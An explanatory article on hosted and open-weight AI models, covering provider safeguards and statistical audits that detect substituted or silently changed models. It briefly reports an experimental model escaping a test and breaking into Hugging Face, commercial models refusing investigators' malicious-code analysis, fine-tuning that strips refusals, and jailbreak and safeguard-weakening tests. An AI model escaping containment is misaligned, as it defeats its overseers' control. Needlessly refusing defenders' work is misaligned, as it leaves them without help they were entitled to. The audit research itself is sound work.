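# Hosted and open-weight AI models: what users can verify and how far providers can control misuse

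## What is the difference between a hosted model and an open-weight model?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly calculating which word or part of a word should come next. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, adjusted during training to make the answers useful. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else has to send their questions to someone who can run it.

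A hosted model is one that a person reaches only through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface) that someone else runs. An API lets a customer's software send requests and get answers back. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta in the United States have released open-weight models, and OpenAI released two, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. If a developer instead keeps the weights private and sells access from its own servers, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with most of its GPT models, the model is proprietary. Every proprietary model is hosted, but an open-weight model can be hosted too, since many companies download published weights and rent out access to them.

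The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides access more finely, into seven levels. These range from models that no outsider can use to models whose developers publish weights, training data and code without restriction. One of the middle levels is an API that offers fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. This lets customers change how the model behaves without having access to its weights.

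### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a virologist asks Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for help with an experiment. The request passes through several steps, and Anthropic controls all of them.

The provider of a hosted model can control access through user accounts. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, and also asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. It can ban accounts, and banned users can appeal. Users can see which documents Anthropic requests, but not everything it considers. For example, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the safeguards for the Opus models, a less capable line, also use "a range of account trust signals", which the company does not list.

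The service also places a system prompt, a block of instructions, ahead of the user's own words. Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its consumer apps, including old versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found long new passages against reproducing lyrics and drawing known characters. When he entered a sample request from the new text, for a birthday banner with a very fast blue hedgehog, he got back the sample reply almost word for word, including its offer of a skateboarding axolotl instead. Anthropic also uses the system prompt for safety. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and that the company largely fixed this by editing the system prompt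 of claude.ai, leaving retraining to future releases.

The prompts Anthropic publishes do not appear to include all of the model's instructions. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions, and the model recited rules for the tool from other instructions that Anthropic does not publish. A model's account of its own input is weaker evidence than a published document, but Willison found this account detailed enough to conclude that crucial portions of the prompt remain private.

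Smaller AI models called safety classifiers then screen the request for dangerous topics and block or divert what they catch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a paper the virologist attached could trigger one. The user sees the outcome and a list of broad categories, but not the exact rule, which Anthropic can change at any time. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A patient's question about a lab result could therefore have been diverted in July but not in August, even though the model behind the service had not changed.

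Virology research still triggers the classifier, and the service then reroutes the request to a weaker model, currently Claude Opus 5. The apps show a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered. The API instead returns a refusal with a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback in advance. OpenAI also reroutes requests, but for different reasons. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the service may switch models for a single message when a conversation turns sensitive or emotional, and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) gives the example of signs of acute distress.

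A provider can technically take such a step without announcing it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, one of its safeguards weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI models, instead of refusing them or switching to another model. The original system card stated that this would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic said the safeguard affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Researchers who had learned of it from a paragraph in the 319-page system card protested within hours, and the company apologised and made the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

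The model then computes an answer, using the weights and precision the provider has chosen. Many providers use quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. This saves memory and money but can slightly change the model's answers. The user sees a model name and the reply, but not these choices. Models also usually pick each next word partly at random, so identical weights can give different answers to the same question. A user therefore can't tell from one odd reply whether anything has changed.

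Classifiers also check the output and can stop an answer midway, which the user does see. The last step is logging. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses, along with its classifiers' results, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can have their content excluded, though OpenAI reserves the right to end that exemption for particular customers and models with written notice. Customers can read the retention policy, but they can't see what happens to their own logs.

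### The same request on a downloaded model

If the virologist instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a laboratory server, confidential data stays in the building and nobody checks an account when the question goes in. The virologist can write the system prompt or leave it out. The developer may have released a safety classifier with the model, but it is a separate program that the virologist can leave off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable. No request moves to another model unless the virologist builds a router. The virologist also picks the level of quantization, sees the whole output, and decides whether to keep logs.

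A downloaded open-weight model keeps one of the developer's controls, its tendency to refuse certain requests, because training built that tendency into the weights. Users can remove this control too, by fine-tuning the model.

Running or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models is expensive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that it takes substantial computing power and expertise, and predicts that misuse of these models will therefore be concentrated among well-resourced actors. For the same reason, most ordinary users will never run a frontier-sized model themselves.

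Releasing a model's weights shifts control from the developer to the user. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected model and asked everyone to switch, but the faulty copies would have stayed in use. Websites that distribute models can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues note stops many casual users, but a determined user can find another copy. This permanence also protects the virologist, whose copy will work the same way next year whatever its developer decides.

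### Three arrangements

In a common middle case between the proprietary service and the laboratory server, one company trains a model and another serves it. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* distinguishes developers, which train a model, from providers, which make it available through an API endpoint (an address that the provider advertises as serving one named model). Many of the most popular open-weight models reach their users this way. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. Some of that traffic may go to the developers' own servers, but any company with the hardware can compete for it.

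When a third party hosts an open-weight model, users have most of the same things to verify as with a proprietary service. The host can add a system prompt, filter requests, quantize the weights heavily or load a smaller model under the same name. But customers, or a researcher acting for them, can obtain the genuine weights and compare their outputs with the host's, which they can't do with a proprietary service. Statistical tests of hosted services often start from such a trusted copy.

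| | Proprietary model, served by its developer | Open-weight model, served by a third-party host | Open-weight model, run by its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the weights? | The developer | Anyone can inspect the published weights; only the host can inspect the copy it runs | The user |
| Who can change the model? | The developer, and customers within limits where it sells fine-tuning | The host | The user |
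| Who can monitor its use? | The developer | The host, but not the developer | The user |
| Who can withdraw it? | The developer, for everyone | The host can stop serving it; nobody can recall the weights | The user, for that copy only |

Real services do not always fit one category. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. When it loosened the biology classifier in August 2026, the change reached Anthropic's own apps first and was due to reach the clouds later. For a while, customers using the same model name could get different answers depending on where they had bought access.

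### What open weights leave closed

Most open-weight models are not open source, although journalists and companies often call them that. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it and a licence that permits nearly any use. Bengio and colleagues explain that most open-weight developers withhold the training code and datasets, and that some attach restrictive licences. Meta does both with its Llama models. A few projects release more. BigScience, a research collaboration, released the data and code for its BLOOM model but restricted how the model could be used.

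*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without the training data and code. A person with the weights can test the model on any question and inspect every stage of its calculation, but cannot read from the weights which texts it learned from or what its developer was trying to train into it.

### Three things that "verify" can mean

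Someone who wants to verify an AI service may want to know which model answered them, whether that model has changed since they last used it, or whether it behaves safely. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

A hosted model's identity depends on more than its weights. Anthropic offers the weights behind Fable 5 under a second name, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners, with the safeguards for certain high-risk fields lifted. Even perfect proof of which weights produced an answer would not show a customer whether it came from Fable or Mythos, because the difference is in the classifiers around the model.

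It is similarly unclear what counts as a change to the model. The August retraining altered the biology classifier and therefore what the service would answer, but Anthropic presented it as an update to the safeguards, not a new model. A hospital that had tested Fable 5 in July would still care that the service's answers had changed. So anyone who claims that "the model has not changed" needs to specify whether they mean only the weights or also the prompt, the classifiers and the routing.

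Safety is the hardest to establish, even for a user who has the weights. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner alters it, but it may have been unsafe from the start. Open release lets more people look for faults, which makes finding them more likely, though Bengio and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee it. Some safety claims are about a company's conduct rather than its model. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that outsiders had no way to verify whether developers followed their published safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. This applies to developers of both hosted and open-weight models.

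### The two claims in dispute

The case against proprietary models begins with the claim that closed access leaves users unable to check what they get. In a joint framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues argue that outsiders can hold open-weight models to account in ways that closed models do not allow, for instance by comparing a developer's statements with the model's behaviour. Providers of closed models disclose a good deal in published prompts, fallback notices and system cards, but users have to take these disclosures on trust. The claim is about whether users could catch a provider whose disclosure was false or missing.

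The case for proprietary models rests on the provider's ability to limit misuse. A provider can identify its customers, watch for abuse, repair a weak safeguard and withdraw a model, but it loses all of these powers over any copies it releases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes risk management for open-weight models as "fundamentally challenging" because users can easily disable external safeguards, such as content filters, and freely tamper with the models. It also credits open-weight models with decentralising power and enabling safety research.

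A provider's control over a model does not guarantee that it can prevent harm. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, doubts that American restrictions can do much once comparable models are free to download from elsewhere. Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones range from several months to about a year. The relevant measure is therefore marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's investigators first turned to commercial American models. Those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the investigators used a Chinese open-weight model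 instead.

Commercial interests influence the argument on both sides. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models, Nvidia sells chips used to run them, and Hugging Face distributes model files.

Both claims could be true, and they may be connected. If a provider tells users when a safeguard has been triggered, attackers find out as well as honest customers. Anthropic defended its silent safeguard on Fable 5 as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its rules, then dropped it because customers could not tell when they were getting less than they had asked for.

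## Can a user tell which model is answering?

Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the advertised name. The usual motive is to save money, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains. A host that sells access to Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, can spend less on hardware by answering with the 70-billion-weight version or a heavily quantized copy of the large one. A host may also send requests to another version temporarily when its servers are overloaded, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) lists misconfiguration as another cause.

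Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to several open-weight models 500 times each. The replies gave at most a family name and a developer, and the models answered questions about size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also dictate the reply through the system prompt. When the researchers' prompt said the model was Llama, models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba mostly gave that name.

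Exam scores are also poor at exposing a quantized copy. An 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test, against 78.2% for the original. Comparing answers word for word fails because even unmodified copies of a model can differ in their output. Cai and colleagues turned off randomness in word choice and sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. No service's output exactly matched the local copy's, probably because of differences in hardware and software. An auditor therefore has to compare patterns across many answers.

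### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats this comparison as a standard statistical problem. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from both the endpoint and a reference model, a trusted copy of the claimed model running with the same settings. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages as prompts, asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.

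The auditor then measures how far apart the two sets are. The similarity *k* of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. From this comes a distance called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), where *P* stands for the reference model's answers and *Q* for the endpoint's:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = average *k* within *P* + average *k* within *Q* − 2 × average *k* between *P* and *Q*

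If one model wrote both sets, an answer from *P* is on average as similar to the answers in *Q* as to the others in *P*, so the terms cancel. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no prompt 80% of the time, but the endpoint does so only 50% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two endpoint answers match with probability 0.50, as do a reference answer and an endpoint answer. The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

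Even samples from the same model never give a distance of exactly zero, so the auditor has to check whether chance could explain the one observed. One way is to pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recompute the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If only 1% of the splits give a distance as large as the observed one, chance is a poor explanation. An auditor who flags an endpoint only when that share is below 5% will wrongly flag a faithful one at most 5% of the time.

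A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a provider adds to its text). Power varied widely around that median. When the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, as an auditor usually must because many APIs return only finished text, they caught a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time. They always caught a swap for a model from another family, and they caught Llama-3.1 70B served in place of the 8B model 75% of the time.

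In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine providers. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the full-precision weights and the commonly used 16-bit version. They flagged eleven of the 31. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed on at least one set of prompts, as did three of Amazon's four, while every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

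A deviation does not show that a host swapped the model, because quantization, a watermark, fine-tuning or a badly implemented setting could also produce one. The size of the deviation gives some indication of how much it matters: Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. But a trivial fault can also produce a large deviation. In a later audit, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the MMD test flagged one endpoint in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one place. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

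### Ranking single answers

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompts repeatedly. A dishonest host that notices the repetition can answer those prompts with the genuine model and other users' prompts with a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed their test to look like ordinary traffic. The auditor sends the endpoint 100 real questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, each only once. A reference model on the auditor's own machine answers each question 100 times.

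The auditor then scores all the answers with the reference model, which can rank all possible next tokens from most to least likely at each step of an answer. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so predictable text scores low and surprising text scores high. For each question, the auditor records where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers, as a fraction *r* between 0 and 1. If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its answer is one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the fractions should spread evenly over many questions. If they bunch together, the endpoint differs from the reference in some way.

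The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

Here *n* is the number of questions, *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest fraction, and (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is the value that fraction would have if the fractions were evenly spread. With four questions, the evenly spread values are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. If the endpoint's answers gave fractions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, *ω*² would be about 0.61, compared with 0.02 for the even spread.

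Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests while varying the share of swapped answers from none to all, and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. Against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, their rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. Both did much better against a host that secretly adds a system prompt designed to weaken a model's safeguards, averaging at least 0.86 for the rank test and 0.75 for MMD. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral, averaging below 0.1. The researchers did not try the rank test against a host that knows exactly how it works.

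### Fingerprinting

A test against one reference model can show that an endpoint is running a different model, but not which one. Fingerprinting tools are designed to identify the model. LLMmap sends a small set of chosen questions and looks for the closest match in a database of known models' answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin built another tool, IRIS, which requests random outputs such as coin tosses and digits. Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and each is biased in its own way, so its answers can be used to identify it.

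Fingerprints are much better at telling different models apart than at telling a model from an altered copy of itself. In earlier research, a classifier trained on models' writing identified the right model about 98% of the time, and told larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate four models from their own 8-bit versions, accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers want fingerprints to survive fine-tuning and changes in deployment, so that the fingerprints can still show where a model came from. A customer who suspects a host of altering a model instead wants a test that detects those changes.

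A fingerprint can also be forged. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a weaker model, after fine-tuning, passed for a stronger one in fingerprint checks.

### Swapping only some of the answers

A host can make detection much harder by swapping answers only some of the time. If it sends a random share *q* of requests to a substitute *R*, the customer gets a mixture:

*Q* = (1 − *q*)*P* + *qR*

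In the yes-or-no example, full substitution lowered the rate of "yes" from 80% to 50%. At *q* = 10%, the rate falls only to 77%, a gap of 3 points instead of 30. The MMD depends on the square of the gap, so it shrinks a hundredfold, from 0.18 to 0.0018. The random error in a measured rate falls only with the square root of the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers to detect a gap one-tenth the size. The number of answers needed grows roughly as 1/*q*². If 100 answers are enough to detect full substitution, detecting a 10% swap takes about 10,000 and a 1% swap about a million.

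Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-weight Llama models with answers from 8-bit quantized versions and applied the MMD test. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized versions, the test detected the swap about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would flag an honest host. For smaller models, the detection rate was below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version.

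Cai and colleagues found log probabilities more revealing. These are the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, and some APIs return them with the text. Even small changes in the weights affect them, though they also vary a little with hardware and software. The auditor needs a reference model to compare them with, and a host can stop supplying them. In March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock service supplied them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method could reliably audit a determined host, and recommended secure hardware that can attest to what it is running.

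The 1/*q*² rule applies only when the auditor averages over all the answers and looks for a slight shift. If some individual answers reveal the substitute, the auditor can count those instead. Suppose half of a substitute's answers have a feature that the genuine model almost never produces. With 10% of requests swapped, about one answer in 20 has the feature, so 100 requests should produce about five such answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that the number of requests needed then grows roughly as 1/*q*, so detecting a 10% swap takes about ten times as many requests as detecting a full one, rather than a hundred times as many. The advantage disappears if the genuine model's answers often have the feature too. Among pairs of commercial models that were distinct enough for the method, IRIS detected a 30% swap 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits. When it already had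 a record of the substitute, it also estimated the swapped share to within four percentage points.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest hosts can also fail a test, because companies can serve the same published weights in different ways. Hosts choose a temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, and some add a default system prompt or a penalty for repetition, usually without documenting it. An auditor who compares them with a single reference setup may accuse an honest host, but loosening the test until every reasonable setup passes can hide real substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) loosened the MMD and rank tests in this way, using 200 requests and short answers. In its main comparisons, neither adapted test ever detected a 10% swap.

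Their own method relies on a difference in pattern. A change of settings makes the whole batch of answers slightly more or less typical of the model, while a substitute adds individual answers that remain odd at any temperature. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and uses it to score each answer:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

The surprisal *s*ₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the *t*-th token, and *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that point. For an answer that came from the model, *z* is usually near 0 and rarely above 3. The auditor next finds the single temperature at which the batch's scores sum to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's settings, and the auditor then counts the answers still above 3. To set the limit for that count, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19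 legitimate setups per experiment and took the most lenient threshold any of them required, which was between five and eight answers out of 200.

API-TAIL was tested on 26 endpoints that served the model they advertised, either Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B. No endpoint triggered a false alarm in more than 6.9% of audits. When 10% of answers came from a substitute model, API-TAIL detected the swap in at least 69% of audits for 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. The method was less reliable when the substitute was closely related to the advertised model. When the substitute was the previous release of Qwen, served from its developer's platform and writing long answers, API-TAIL detected the swap in at most 7% of audits, even with a quarter of the answers swapped.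 Endpoints running 4-bit weights also passed the audit when answers were short.

A test from Tencent removes the need to run the model locally. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) take token probabilities from a trusted service, such as the developer's own API, and need only text from the host under test. They send the host 12 fixed prompts, 50 times each, and ask for one token at a time. They sort the replies into categories and compare each category's observed share *θ* with the probability *π* from the reference, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

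KL = Σ *θ*ᵢ log(*θ*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ)

The result is zero when the two match. Small samples push it slightly above zero by chance, so Wu and colleagues subtract the amount expected from chance. On a DeepSeek model, the official service scored −0.0007, in effect zero. Six routes through other companies scored between 0.12 and 0.57, too much for chance to explain. These routes behaved differently on those 12 prompts at that time, but the scores do not establish whether the hosts had changed the weights, the precision or a setting. Given Mei and colleagues' results, some of the six may have been serving the right model in their own way.

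A host's average deviation can be low even if its answers are occasionally far off, so Wu and colleagues also collected 20 answers of 500 tokens from each service and looked at the worst ones. StreamLake had the lowest typical deviation of all seven services but the second-highest maximum. DigitalOcean had the highest maximum, and its pass rate on a benchmark of command-line tasks fell from 82.6% on the quarter of tasks with the least model output to 13.6% on the quarter with the most. Rare large errors may do more damage in long tasks, but the researchers treat this as exploratory because timeouts and rate limits could also have contributed to the drop.

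### The shadow API audit

The largest discrepancies come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for services that sell indirect access to proprietary models, bypass the developers' regional restrictions and do not document where they send requests. Their customers include researchers, because OpenAI's API is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran, and official prices are high for many students and academics.

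To find these services, Zhang and colleagues started with the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 called a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other code that called the same addresses, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 resellers used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who gave no clear information about who they were ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed.

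Between September and December 2025, the team tested three popular resellers in depth. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the LLMmap fingerprint check, meaning their closest match in the database was not the advertised model. Another three matched the right model, but at a suspiciously large distance. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of these resellers charged the official GPT-5 price.

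These matches are evidence of substitution but don't prove it. In a trial where the researchers knew the right answers, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. In four of the eleven mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which is hard to explain as a way of saving money. The two supposed copies of GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on a mathematics competition, far better than a model as small as GLM-4-9B should do. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models.

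The drops in accuracy do not depend on the fingerprints. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, while the models that all three resellers offered under the same name scored about 37%. On a legal reasoning test, the resellers' models scored 40 to 43 points below the official service. Higher prices did not reliably indicate better quality.

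Yet Gemini-2.5-flash had passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect the resellers were serving the real model with its reasoning turned down or off to save money. A hidden system prompt or a shortened input could have a similar effect. So a fingerprint match does not prove the host is using the model's normal settings, and it cannot rule out a close imitation or a quantized copy. It also covers only the tested requests, since a reseller can change its source the next day. Some sellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their price pages, which at best record one such check.

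Resellers can mislead researchers as well as waste their money. When Zhang and colleagues tried known jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness with one technique, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A safety paper based on a reseller's version would have made Google's model look safer than it was. The three resellers were not a random sample, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14.

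### Where the reference comes from

All these methods compare the endpoint with something the auditor trusts. For an open-weight model, that can be the published weights, and another auditor can repeat the test later with the same file. But the auditor may not have the hardware to run the model. According to Wu and colleagues, the developer of Kimi K2, a large Chinese open-weight model, says that running it with long inputs takes at least 16 data-centre graphics processors. An auditor without that hardware has to rent a reference copy and trust whoever runs it.

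For a proprietary model, the only reference is the developer's own service, which is enough for some of the methods to work as a check on a reseller. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, builds fingerprints from reference endpoints for 16 models, including versions of Claude and GPT.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Requests to the tested service | Can it check a reseller of a proprietary model? |
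|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted source | About 250 per test | Yes, against the official service |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights | 100 | No |
| LLMmap fingerprinting | A database of known models' answers | 3 to 8 per identification | Yes, if the model is in the database |
| IRIS | Answers from a trusted source and from likely substitutes | Varies; a pilot sets the number | Yes |
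| API-TAIL | The weights | 200 in the main experiments | No |
| Ventor-QTest | Token probabilities from a trusted service | 600 one-token requests and 20 long answers | Only if the official service supplies the probabilities |

None of these methods can check the official service itself, because they use it as the reference. If a developer quantized its model for every customer, the reference would be quantized too, and a faithful reseller would still match it. The people most exposed to dishonest resellers are also the least able to test them, because those who buy from a shadow API when they can't access the official one can't access the reference either.

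## Can a user tell when a hosted model has changed?

A user with no trusted copy of a model can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. This works even for a proprietary model served by its developer. It is difficult because answers also vary when nobody has changed anything.

### What a version name promises

Some model names always point to the newest version. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, developers could access the new version as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). A version-pinned endpoint has a date or number in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which signals that the model behind it will stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers rely on this stability to keep their software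 working, researchers rely on it to repeat experiments, and regulators rely on it to assume that the model they assessed is still in service.

A provider's promise not to change a released model usually covers the weights, not the prompt, classifiers or software around them. Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number.

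### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. For each possible next token *i*, a model computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the service turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

As the temperature *T* approaches 0, the token with the highest score gets nearly all the probability, so a customer who requests a temperature of 0 might expect the same answer every time.

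The answers still vary because computers round their results, which can make a total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A model's scores come from a huge number of additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same request can get slightly different scores depending on which other requests share its batch. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argue that this changing server load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers.

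*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type or number of graphics processors can also alter a model's answers significantly. Models that reason at length are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning. Answers can also vary because of caching, in which a server reuses stored calculations for text it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes experiments in which every request ran alone, which removed the effect of batching. With the cache off, the answers repeated exactly. The paper also cites research in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

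Providers can remove the batching effect, but doing so adds overhead. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post by Morph, which sells code-editing models, gives figures of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, complete agreement after a fix, and about 34% overhead for full determinism.

### From exams to single tokens

In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. The researchers attributed GPT-4's drop partly to the June version being less responsive to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Because they compared versions openly identified as different, the study showed how much an update can change a model's behaviour but did not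 test whether users could detect an unannounced update.

Exams are also expensive to repeat. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Chauvin and colleagues use the shortest possible request instead of an exam. Their auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and requests the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. APIs that support this return log probabilities for between 5 and 20 tokens. The auditor repeats the request many times and ignores the token generated in reply.

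Log probabilities fluctuate too, for the reasons above, but around a steady average if the model stays the same. The auditor therefore averages each token's log probability over an earlier and a later period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor fills in the lowest value on that list. The distance between the periods is the average gap between the averages:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

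Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the earlier and later periods, and *n* is the number of tokens.

Suppose there is only one token, with four readings in each period. The earlier readings are −0.49, −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52, and the later ones are −0.59, −0.60, −0.61 and −0.62. The averages are −0.505 and −0.605, so *S* is 0.10. To check this against chance, the auditor pools the values and splits them again, as in Model Equality Testing. Eight values can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a distance as large as 0.10, so *p* = 2/70, or about 0.03. With three readings per period, there would be only 20 ways, so *p* could never fall below 0.10, however much the model had changed.

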